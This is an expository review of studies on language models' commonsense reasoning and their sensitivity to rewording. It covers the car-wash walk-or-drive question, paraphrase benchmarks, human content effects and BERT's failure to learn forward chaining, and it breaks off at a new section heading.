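In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 meters away, should you walk or drive? Many chatbots recommended walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be at the car wash.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models six wordings of this question and six wordings each of two similar ones, about filling the tank at a gas station and replacing a flat tire at a tire shop. The models could not write out any reasoning, so the researchers compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the answer.

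Six of the seven models, including four sizes of Qwen3 (2025), preferred walking in every wording of the car wash question. Across all three questions, these six answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B (2025), preferred driving in every wording of the car wash question and in 16 of its 18 prompts overall.

All seven models therefore had a stability of 100% on the car wash question, whether they were right or wrong. To find out what their answers depended on, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. For each distance $d$, they calculated

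$$s(d)=\log\frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})}$$

A model that always took account of the car would have a negative $s$ at every distance, and the distance would hardly matter. Instead, the car wash results followed the coffee shop results closely:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is negative and stays roughly the same at all distances. For coffee 10 meters away, GPT-OSS-120B had an $s$ of about 0.9, so it rated walking about 2.5 times as likely as driving. Adding its $\delta$ of about −2.5 gives −1.6 for the car wash, which makes driving about five times as likely as walking. The model answered correctly because its preference for walking was weak. The other six preferred walking more strongly and switched to driving only at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

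These measurements show how strongly distance affects the models' immediate answers compared with the need for the car. The models might answer differently after writing out their reasoning.

### Taking the hidden requirement away

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may just favor driving in general. If so, it would also recommend driving when someone only wants to buy a gift card there. Detecting this bias requires an edit that changes the right answer, as in contrast sets.

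Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes a hidden requirement and changes which choice is better. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people rated each version, and a pair stayed in the set only if at least four of them agreed on the better choice in both versions. Ten models then answered each version seven times with their usual reasoning settings.

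| Model | Correct when the requirement applies | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 99% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 99% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 80% | 61% |
| People | 96% | 90% |

Claude Opus 4.6 got about 81% of pairs right. Its results in the first column are perfect, but in 19 of the 100 pairs its most frequent answer was the cautious choice in both versions. Llama 4 Scout made both kinds of error and got only about 40% of pairs right. The human scores are somewhat too high, because the ratings behind them were also used to choose which pairs to keep.

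When models missed a requirement, it was usually that an object has to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. On scenarios with this requirement, models averaged 73%, and GPT-5.4 scored only 47%. The average was at least 92% on every other kind of scenario. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

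A model can answer the car wash question incorrectly even if it has the information that washing a car requires the car. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) the question 20 times under each of several conditions. The model never answered correctly when given only the question. It answered correctly 85% of the time when instructed to work through the situation, task, action and result. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only from 0% to 30%.

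A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), gave the same instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), which answered correctly in all 100 trials. Every answer mentioned that the car had to be there, so the instructions did more than make the model favor driving. But when the researchers placed the instructions inside two longer prompts, without changing the question, the scores fell to 0% and 30%.

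Both experiments used a single question, whereas Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They added numbers to make a calculation seem appropriate. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and did not go on to plan the task. Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) passed 55% of the time, GPT-5.5 (2026) 46% and the weakest of the 12 models 9%. These scores are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers kept requests that had already fooled a strong model.

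Sometimes a model mentioned the problem but completed the task anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the original task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct, and they conclude that the framing of the task suppresses knowledge the models have. For these cases the conclusion is almost true by definition, since the models had already mentioned the problem. The test doesn't explain the cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of all requests to Claude Opus 4.7.

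### Commonsense questions in several wordings

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) comes closer to testing rewording directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (2025) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) each reworded about 13,000 general questions. More than half came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and the rest from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, and ARC, a school science test. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) then answered the original and both rewordings of each question, with the options in eight different orders.

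Choi counted a wording as passed only if the model was right in all eight orders, and kept the questions on which it passed one or two of the three wordings. These made up 30% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, 18% in MMLU and 16% in ARC. Wording therefore seems to have mattered most on the commonsense test. Some of the difference may instead arise because CommonsenseQA has five options and the others have four, since one wrong answer in eight orders was enough to fail a wording.

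These changes barely affected average accuracy. Before the selection, Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.5% on the original wordings, 77.0% on Gemini's rewordings and 79.2% on Claude's, so most of its changes cancelled out, as RoBERTa's did on PaRTE.

Choi next tested ten models on the remaining questions. For each question, Choi calculated the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings, then averaged over all questions. Choi reported the result on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts back to percentage points. A model that was always right on two wordings and always wrong on the third would have a standard deviation of roughly 50 points.

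| Model | Accuracy | Average spread between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 78.1% | 22.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 86.9% | 10.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 88.2% | 10.4 points |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | 80.2% | 13.9 points |
| Qwen3 30B (2025) | 86.6% | 11.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 85.0% | 9.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 87.6% | 9.3 points |

Llama 3.1 8B looks especially bad because Choi chose questions that it had answered inconsistently. No person checked the rewordings. Two models wrote them, with access to the correct answer and instructions to keep the meaning. Choi treats the similar average scores as a sign that the rewordings are good.

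Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They used GPT-4o mini (2024) to reword each of about 53,000 questions from six tests in five ways, leaving the answer options unchanged. They then gave the original and reworded questions to 34 models, the best of which were Mistral Large (2024) and Qwen2.5 72B (2024). Depending on the test, the average model gave the same answer to all six versions of 70% to 85% of the questions. Most models also scored lower on the reworded questions, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU, but their ranking hardly changed.

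HellaSwag is the most direct test of common sense among the six, but its result is hard to interpret. The rewording prompt instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. Many HellaSwag items break off mid-sentence, and the right ending continues the sentence. If the rewording already finishes it, the reworded item may not fit any of the four endings.

*HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) also changes the form of the question, for example by reversing it. It gives a case in which GPT-4o (2024) answered the original correctly but failed variants based on the same knowledge. Such variants can require different reasoning, so failing them is not purely an effect of wording.

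The newest models tested on reworded everyday situations gave mostly stable answers, but those answers were opinions rather than inferences. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine pairs. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts about dilemmas such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolor in from the rain first. Four models showed no reliable shift in their overall choices, though individual answers could again have changed without moving the average.

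### Changing the words and changing the grammar

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, measured the effects of changing vocabulary and grammar separately. They tested 23 models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B (all 2025). Llama 3.3 70B (2024) wrote both sets of rewordings. For the vocabulary set, it replaced words with synonyms. For the grammar set, a program analysed each sentence and picked a suitable change, such as active to passive, and Llama then made that change.

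| Test | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (15,858 multiple-choice questions) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD (1,000 questions answered from a passage) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA (135 clinical questions, marked out of 50) | 1.25 marks | 0.54 marks |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of grammar. Their own example suggests another reason for the large loss on MMLU. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. The synonym version changed this name to "Ladder of necessities" and the wrong option "Goal-setting" to "Objective-establishing".

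Llama was told to keep technical terms, but it did not do so here. A careful reader can still find the answer, because a ladder has higher and lower rungs. But a psychology student who knows the theory by name might hesitate, so the new version tests the ability to interpret an odd phrase as well as knowledge of Maslow.

The grammatical version of this question left all four answer options unchanged, while the synonym version altered them. On SQuAD, the researchers had Llama keep the answer's wording in the passage intact when it substituted synonyms, and the two kinds of rewording had similar effects. Much of the extra loss from synonym substitution on MMLU may therefore come from altered answer options.

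MMLU tests specialised knowledge, which often depends on exact terms. Commonsense questions contain few such terms, so replacing "hammer" or "broke" with a synonym is less likely to spoil a question. The 7.7-point loss is therefore a poor estimate for commonsense tasks, and probably too high. The finding about which of the two effects is larger may carry over better, because new names and synonyms also changed more of BERT's and RoBERTa's answers to Winograd sentences than most grammatical changes did.

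### When the rewording damages the question

A damaged question lowers the score even of a model that is indifferent to wording. Suppose that rewording makes a share $d$ of the questions unanswerable, and that a model with accuracy $A$ guesses among $k$ options on those. Its score then falls by

$$d\left(A-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

GPT-OSS-120B scored 86.1% on the original MMLU questions and 9.7 points lower when words were replaced with synonyms. If the synonyms had made 15% of the questions unanswerable, so that the model had to guess, its score would have dropped by about 9.2 points. The 15% is only an illustration, because nobody counted the unanswerable questions, but the scores don't rule it out. Lost information could also explain why Llama 3.3 70B scored 9.3 points lower on questions it had reworded itself.

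Automatic checks often miss changes in a question's meaning. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B (both 2024) reworded 599 ARC questions for each other to answer. A program checked that each rewording was not empty, differed from the original and was at least 60% as long. It did not check meaning, and the study reports that some rewordings added or left out information. On the easier questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% and Mistral's from 84% to 74%. Mistral's accuracy may have fallen further because it is more sensitive to wording or because Qwen wrote worse rewordings.

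Lunardi and colleagues argue that their rewordings kept the original meaning, since models gave more distinct answers as the number of versions grew. However, adding a version can never reduce the number of distinct answers, even if it is a bad rewording. They also found the same average accuracy, 54%, on the first and fifth rewordings, which shows only that the two sets were about equally good or equally bad. The researchers plan manual checks.

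Automatic grading can go wrong in a similar way. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which hidden requirement a pair of scenarios was about and had it grade the answers. In scenarios where the requirement did not apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

Machine-written rewordings can also make models look too consistent, as they usually did for RoBERTa in the ParaNLU tests. Poor rewordings make models look more sensitive to wording than they are, while rewordings that change little make them look less sensitive, so we can't correct the published figures without reading the questions.

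### Sentence patterns that models link to a subject

A model might also learn that questions on a certain subject usually have a certain grammatical form, and use the form as a clue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created this situation by fine-tuning versions of OLMo 2 (2024) with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples of facts, such as which country a city is in. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. The researchers then stated the facts in patterns from other subjects.

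The instruction-trained 13-billion-parameter version completed 94% of the facts when they were worded in their usual pattern, but only 40% when they were worded in a pattern from another subject. The smallest version fell from 93% to 42%, so greater size did not reduce the drop. On ordinary paraphrases within the same subject, scores rose with size from 53% to 84%.

Replacing words with their opposites barely affected the 13-billion-parameter version, which still scored 93%. This is weaker evidence of pattern matching than it seems, because a question like "Where is Paris undefined?" has no better answer than "France". The score fell to 13% when random words filled the same pattern, so the model was not relying on the pattern alone.

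These experiments show that models can learn to associate grammar with a subject when the training data links them perfectly, but natural text links them less strictly. Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished models, including GPT-4o (2024), using prompts that ask whether a message is positive or negative. With synonyms in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 69% in familiar patterns and 36% in unfamiliar ones.

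However, the researchers classed a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it did not. The unfamiliar group would probably score lower than the familiar group after any small change, because it consisted of patterns the model had already answered incorrectly. The researchers also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these prompts, and they did not test reasoning models.

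### Whether larger models are less sensitive

Kostić and colleagues report that larger models lost more points on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. But a model that scores close to chance has few points to lose. Llama 3.2 1B (2024) scored 25.7%, about the same as guessing among four options, and lost only 0.9 points. The last column of the table therefore shows each loss divided by the part of the original score above 25%.

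| Model | Original score | Loss from synonyms | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 62.8% | 8.1 points | 21% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 76.5% | 9.5 points | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 80.4% | 9.3 points | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 86.1% | 9.7 points | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |

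By this measure, larger models were mostly less sensitive, although Gemma 3 4B (2025), at 18%, was an exception. Damaged questions would lower every model's score by about the same proportion, so the difference between 24% and 16% is better evidence of real sensitivity than the loss itself. Larger models also tended to lose fewer points on SQuAD and AMEGA.

The improvement seems to level off as models grow. In Choi's tests, the spread between wordings halved from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, though partly because of how Choi selected the questions. It hardly changed from 70B to 405B. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with written-out reasoning on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 67.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 81.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The share of answers that changed after rewording showed no clear trend. It was 10.9%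 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.0%, 9.9% and 9.5% for the larger ones. In *WinoWhat*, too, LLaMA 2's loss from rewording shrank as the model grew but did not disappear.

Lunardi and colleagues found that accuracy and consistency rose together among models with more than 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent (−0.51). Four of the weakest had identical scores on all six tests, each close to 25%. They probably chose the same option number every time, so, as with $P_C$, their perfect consistency is not evidence of reasoning.

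Larger models therefore tend to be less sensitive to wording, but some of this simply reflects higher accuracy.

### Whether written-out reasoning helps

The available tests don't show that reasoning before answering reduces the effect of a question's wording, though it might, because the model can restate the question in its own words. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, none of the five models became more consistent with reasoning switched on, and two went from being consistent on all ten pairs to being consistent on nine. With so few pairs, the test could detect only a very large effect.

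Lunardi and colleagues tried step-by-step prompts on their models, sampling five reasoning attempts and taking the majority answer. Accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, and consistency fell by about 7%. Many of these models could not follow the prompts reliably, and few had any training in reasoning.

Step-by-step prompts didn't improve the paired results in Li and colleagues' study either. The researchers measured the difference between how often a model answered cautiously when the requirement applied and how often it did so when the requirement was absent. Asking four models to think step by step changed this difference by about one percentage point at most. A prompt to list the necessary conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because it began to infer requirements that weren't there. The models were already using their default reasoning settings, so these results show the effect of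 an extra instruction rather than of reasoning as a whole.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) compared the same models with and without extended reasoning, but with each question in a single English wording. Its 100 questions resemble the car wash question. For example, one asks whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. Scores fell in some categories, but each category has only five questions.

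Answers also varied between runs of the same question, and this variation can be mistaken for an effect of rewording. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 74.0% of the questions correctly in every run, while its average accuracy was 80.3%. The paper reports ten runs per question for each model but also a total of 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs per question.

The most encouraging result is still Jo's, which came from instructions to spell out the task in the car wash question. None of these studies compares a frontier model with and without reasoning on a large set of reworded commonsense questions, so the effect of reasoning on consistency remains unknown.

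### Whether training on rewordings helps

Choi fine-tuned three small models on 2,194 of the general questions. The models learned to restate each question, write a paraphrase and then answer. On 470 other questions, the spread between wordings fell for all three:

| Model | Spread before | Spread after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 22.0 points | 16.2 points | 78.1% | 79.8% |
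| Mistral 7B (2024) | 15.8 points | 13.8 points | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | 13.9 points | 13.2 points | 80.2% | 82.1% |

The gains were modest, and Llama 3.1 8B remained well behind the untrained 70B version, whose spread was 10.7 points. On mathematics questions, Llama became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

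The fine-tuned models also received a different test prompt, with an instruction to paraphrase the question before answering, which may have produced some of the improvement. Any fine-tuning on similar questions might also make a model more consistent, as training on WinoGrande did for RoBERTa. To isolate the effect of the rewordings, a study would have to train a second copy of each model on the same questions in one wording only and test both copies with the same prompt.

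## What consistent and inconsistent answers show about reasoning

Researchers who find that rewording changes a model's answers often conclude that the model does not reason. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that applies a rule gives answers that fit the rule in every equivalent wording of a problem.
2. Pretrained transformers do not give such answers.
3. Therefore, pretrained transformers do not apply the rule.

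The conclusion follows from the two premises, but how well the second premise holds depends on the model. It is true of the 2018 and 2019 models that scored about 50% on RICA's statements. Nobody has given the strongest models of 2026 a comparable test, and many of the rewordings researchers have tried since 2024 may have changed what the question asks.

A model that answers inconsistently may still have the relevant rule. Suppose a model is told that A is smaller than B. It correctly says that A is "more" likely to fit into B, but wrongly says that A is "more" likely to contain B. The second answer shows that the model didn't apply the rule correctly to the sentence with "contain", but not whether it applied the rule to the sentence with "fit into". We could conclude that the model lacks the rule only if we assumed that any system with a rule applies it every time.

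### A model may misread the sentence

In the statement "A is smaller than B, so A is not ___ likely to fit into B", the correct word is "less". A model that overlooks "not" will answer "more", which would be correct if the sentence didn't contain "not". The model has made the right inference about size from a misread sentence.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that a test score always reflects both the ability being tested and the ability to interpret and carry out the task. They call the difficulty of interpreting and carrying out the task "task demands", a term from research on children. A child may fail a test just because the question is confusing.

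Researchers tested 13 base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters on more and less demanding versions of the same tasks. One task was to predict the last word of a passage. In the less demanding version, they measured the probability the model gave to the right word directly after the passage. In the more demanding version, they first asked the model which word was most likely to come next. The models generally did better without the question, and the difference was smaller for larger models. The researchers found a similar pattern for number puzzles and judgements of grammar. On trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the link between this difference and model size was not statistically significant.

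Hu and Frank changed how they tested the models rather than how a problem was worded, but awkward wording could have the same effect. It might lower a small model's score more than a large one's, even if both had learned the rule.

However, misreading doesn't easily explain errors after trivial changes in wording. Swapping in new names or synonyms changed nearly a third of BERT's and RoBERTa's answers to Winograd sentences, even though "Lucy explained her theory" is no harder to read than "Sid explained his theory". The scoring method probably caused some of the changed answers.

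Testers can also check whether a model is misreading the problem. A model that overlooks "not" should give the answer that fits the sentence without it, across many different rules. It should also answer correctly when the tester words the same comparison without a negation. If the model's errors don't fit any particular misreading, then misreading is a much less likely explanation.

### A model may have a rule but apply it unreliably

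Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when someone tests it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with introducing the distinction and applies it to machines. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday", for example, still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a floating object than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and they may drop toys only because they can't yet control their hands well.

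A simple calculation shows how much unreliability could matter in a test like RICA. Suppose a model applies a rule to a share $r$ of the wordings, chosen at random, and guesses between two answers on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$r+\frac{1-r}{2}=\frac{1+r}{2}$$

If $r$ is 0.8, the accuracy is 90%, and the probability of getting all 24 forms of a RICA rule right is $0.9^{24}$, or about 8%. A model that has each rule and uses it four times out of five would therefore fail RICA's strict standard for most rules. Although passing all 24 forms is strong evidence against guessing, failing one is only weak evidence that a model lacks the rule.

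There is some direct evidence that models have rules they don't apply reliably. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who traced the internal circuits models use for syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion). They found mechanisms that work independently of what the argument is about, but these are entangled with the model's knowledge of the world, so the subject matter can still affect the answer.

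This objection could excuse any failure, so Firestone proposes removing the obstacle and testing again. For example, chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language.

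Firestone gives a similar example for machines. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but they did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The images were clear enough and the networks had the same two answer choices as people, so Firestone regards the failure as a real difference in ability. The networks were not transformers, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence about language models.

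The same method leads to different conclusions about different language models. Neither ordinary names nor fine-tuning helped the 2019 models much on RICA's human-written statements, so they probably lacked more than familiarity with the task. But a single worked example nearly doubled GPT-4 Turbo's pair accuracy on Winograd sentences with misleading characters, so its earlier failures must have been partly failures of performance.

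Repeating a test can also help show why a model answers inconsistently. If it applies a rule unreliably, it should make errors on different wordings each time, or on different wordings for different rules. If its answers depend on particular words, it should keep making errors on the same wordings.

### People also change their answers

People's reasoning depends on what a problem is about, not just on its logical form. Psychologists call this a content effect. Consider two arguments:

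- Every student reads, and some readers are also essay writers, so there must be students who write essays.
- Every student reads, and some readers are also professors, so there must be students who are professors.

Both arguments are invalid, because the people who write essays or are professors might not be students. Yet people often accept the first, whose conclusion is easier to believe, and are much less likely to accept the second. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

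Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested language models for the same effect and later added experiments with people. Belief and logic agree in their syllogisms when the conclusion is believable and the argument is valid, or when the conclusion is unbelievable and the argument is invalid. Both people and models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted.

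*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) repeats the comparison with 14 newer models. The table's first three rows are calculated from the regressions that Lampinen and colleagues published, and the others come from the newer study. The two studies used different syllogisms, so the most useful comparison is within each row.

| Model | Accuracy when belief supports logic | Accuracy when belief conflicts with logic |
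|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M (2023) | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 (2023) | 92% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 82% | 35% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking (2025) | 86% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 100% | 98.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so PaLM 2-M's answers depended mostly on whether the conclusion was believable. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly showed this content effect, so training on human text does not make it unavoidable, at least for short logic problems. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists other studies that found content effects in language models, including one that tested several other kinds of logical inference.

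Lampinen and colleagues also had Chinchilla choose a valid conclusion from a list of all the possible ones, instead of judging a single conclusion. Its accuracy was then far above chance, and belief affected it less. This fits the idea that a model can have an ability that some tests hide.

#### Abstract and familiar rules

Content has an even clearer effect on people in the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you need to turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose D, but many choose 3 instead of 7. They do much better when the cards represent drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Then it's obvious that you need to check the person with a beer and the 16-year-old.

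In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, people had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six (17%). Even the participants who took longest, more than 80 seconds, got only about 16% of the abstract problems right, compared with about 38% of the realistic ones. (Both figures are calculated from the paper's regression.) Training in mathematics helps, but Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics students and professional mathematicians still got less than half of the abstract problems right.

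#### Everyday situations

Studdiford and Lupyan found large content effects in everyday situations too. In one scenario, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People correctly chose "colder" 79% of the time, but less than 1% of the time when stew replaced the coffee.

The form of the question also mattered. People did well when they were told that the soup got colder and asked where it was, but they often failed when told that it was on the table and asked what happened to it, even though both questions depend on the same fact about stoves.

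Inattention alone does not explain these errors. Studdiford and Lupyan tested 70 more people and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. A wrong answer the first time raised the odds of a wrong answer the second time almost fourfold, and some people defended their mistakes.

But some of the "errors" may be sensible readings of an odd story. Someone who mentions stew and then says that Ali turned on the stove usually means that Ali is going to heat the stew. Participants who chose "warmer" may have assumed this and so answered a slightly different question from the one the researchers intended.

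#### What the comparison with people proves

People also change their answers for irrelevant reasons, so if doing that proved that a system doesn't reason, people wouldn't reason either. Studdiford and Lupyan call that conclusion dubious, and it does count against the first premise as stated.

Even so, the comparison doesn't show that the models reason. People may be matching patterns when they make these mistakes, and Studdiford and Lupyan think they often are. They examined Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers were most like people's. Some of its attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between words) responded mainly to content, such as whether a painting or a mountain was north of Ali. Others responded to the abstract relation, such as north or south. When the researchers switched off the heads that responded to content, the model's answers became much less like people's.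 Switching off the abstract heads had less effect than switching off randomly chosen heads. This suggests that content produces the model's human-like pattern of right and wrong answers. The researchers couldn't do the same experiment on people.

Human content effects arise when a person's beliefs or expectations point to a different answer. Changing a name gives people no such reason to change their answer, and they kept the same answer on about 94% of reworded Winograd sentences. The human evidence therefore does much less to excuse a model that changes its answer when Sid is renamed Lucy than one that accepts a believable but invalid argument.

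Given these objections, the first premise needs more conditions. A system's answers will fit a rule in every wording if the system has the rule, reads each sentence correctly, applies the rule every time, and doesn't let other beliefs override it. An inconsistent model must fail at least one of these conditions, but we can't tell which from the inconsistency alone.

### Whether consistent answers show reasoning

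Consistent answers don't prove that a model is reasoning. A bag-of-words model scored 100% for consistency on ParaNLU's abductive problems, but its accuracy was barely above chance. It is harder to judge whether a model that is both consistent and accurate is reasoning.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied such a case with BERT in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They created SimpleLogic, a set of logic problems that need no everyday knowledge and always use the same sentence patterns. A short problem might include the fact that Alice is kind and calm, and the rules that anyone kind and calm is happy and anyone happy is brave. The question is whether it follows that Alice is brave.

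A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every problem of this kind. It starts with the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats. In the example, the first step adds "happy" and the second adds "brave", so the problem has a depth of two. The real problems had 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and depths from zero to six.

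#### BERT could represent the procedure

Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT can do forward chaining. They set its parameters by hand so that the first layer organises the text and each later layer carries out one step. A BERT with $n$ layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem that takes up to $n-2$ steps, so the standard 12-layer version can handle up to ten. The hand-built model solved all the problems.

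The researchers then tested whether ordinary training would lead BERT to such a procedure. They used two methods to generate problems, with 560,000 from each for training and testing. In the "rules first" method, a program picked facts and rules at random and worked out which conclusions followed. In the "answers first" method, it randomly picked which adjectives would be true of Alice and then chose facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce every possible SimpleLogic problem, but some problems are more likely with one than the other.

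The table gives BERT's accuracy at four of the seven depths. For the last row, the researchers slightly changed the "answers first" method so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
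| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, altered | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

BERT did almost perfectly on new problems from the same source as its training problems. On problems from another source, its accuracy fell to between 55% and 70% at depth six. Forward chaining works equally well on problems from both sources, so BERT had not learned it.

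#### What BERT learned instead

Part of the explanation is that the number of rules can be used to guess the answer. Adding a rule can allow new conclusions but can never make a proven conclusion unprovable, so a conclusion is more likely to follow when a problem has more rules. Among the "rules first" problems, the answer was "true" in 50% of those with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80.

Zhang and colleagues call such clues statistical features. This one comes from logic rather than from the habits of crowd workers, so it will appear in almost any collection of logic problems unless someone removes it.

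The researchers removed the clue for problems with up to 80 rules by generating about ten times as many problems as they needed and keeping a balanced selection. The original BERT scored 88.3% on the balanced problems at depth six, compared with 95.5% on the unbalanced ones, so it had been using the clue. A new BERT trained on the balanced problems scored 68.1% on the "answers first" problems at depth six, compared with 57.3% for the original.

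Removing every clue is much harder. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also help predict the answer, and the clues are stronger in combination. To balance the answers for just one combination of these three clues, the researchers would have had to generate at least 56 times as many problems. There may be many other clues that nobody has identified.

BERT may have learned more than crude clues. After training on "rules first" problems, it was still at least 99% accurate on "answers first" problems up to depth two. It may have learned to take one or two steps correctly without learning to repeat them. When it was trained on "answers first" problems and tested on "rules first" ones, its accuracy fell to 53% at depth two and then rose to 69% at depth six. A model that followed the right procedure but made occasional mistakes should do worse on deeper problems, so the rise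 suggests that some other feature of those problems was helping BERT.

Rewordings can share a weakness if one method produces all of them. After fine-tuning, for example, the best models did well on RICA's generated statements but not on the ones people wrote. High consistency is better evidence that a model is using a rule when the test items come from several independent sources and differ from the training examples in ways that don't affect the answer.

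Zhang and colleagues tested only BERT, a 2018 model that had to answer without writing out steps, so their results don't show that later models can't learn such procedures. In 2026, AI models produced mathematical proofs that passed computer checks, which shows that AI can now build long chains of valid deduction. Such proofs don't test whether a model supplies the unstated knowledge that everyday inference needs, or whether it does so however a problem is worded. Studdiford and Lupyan know of no evidence that training in formal problem solving carries over to everyday problems.

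### Reasoning and pattern matching as a matter of degree

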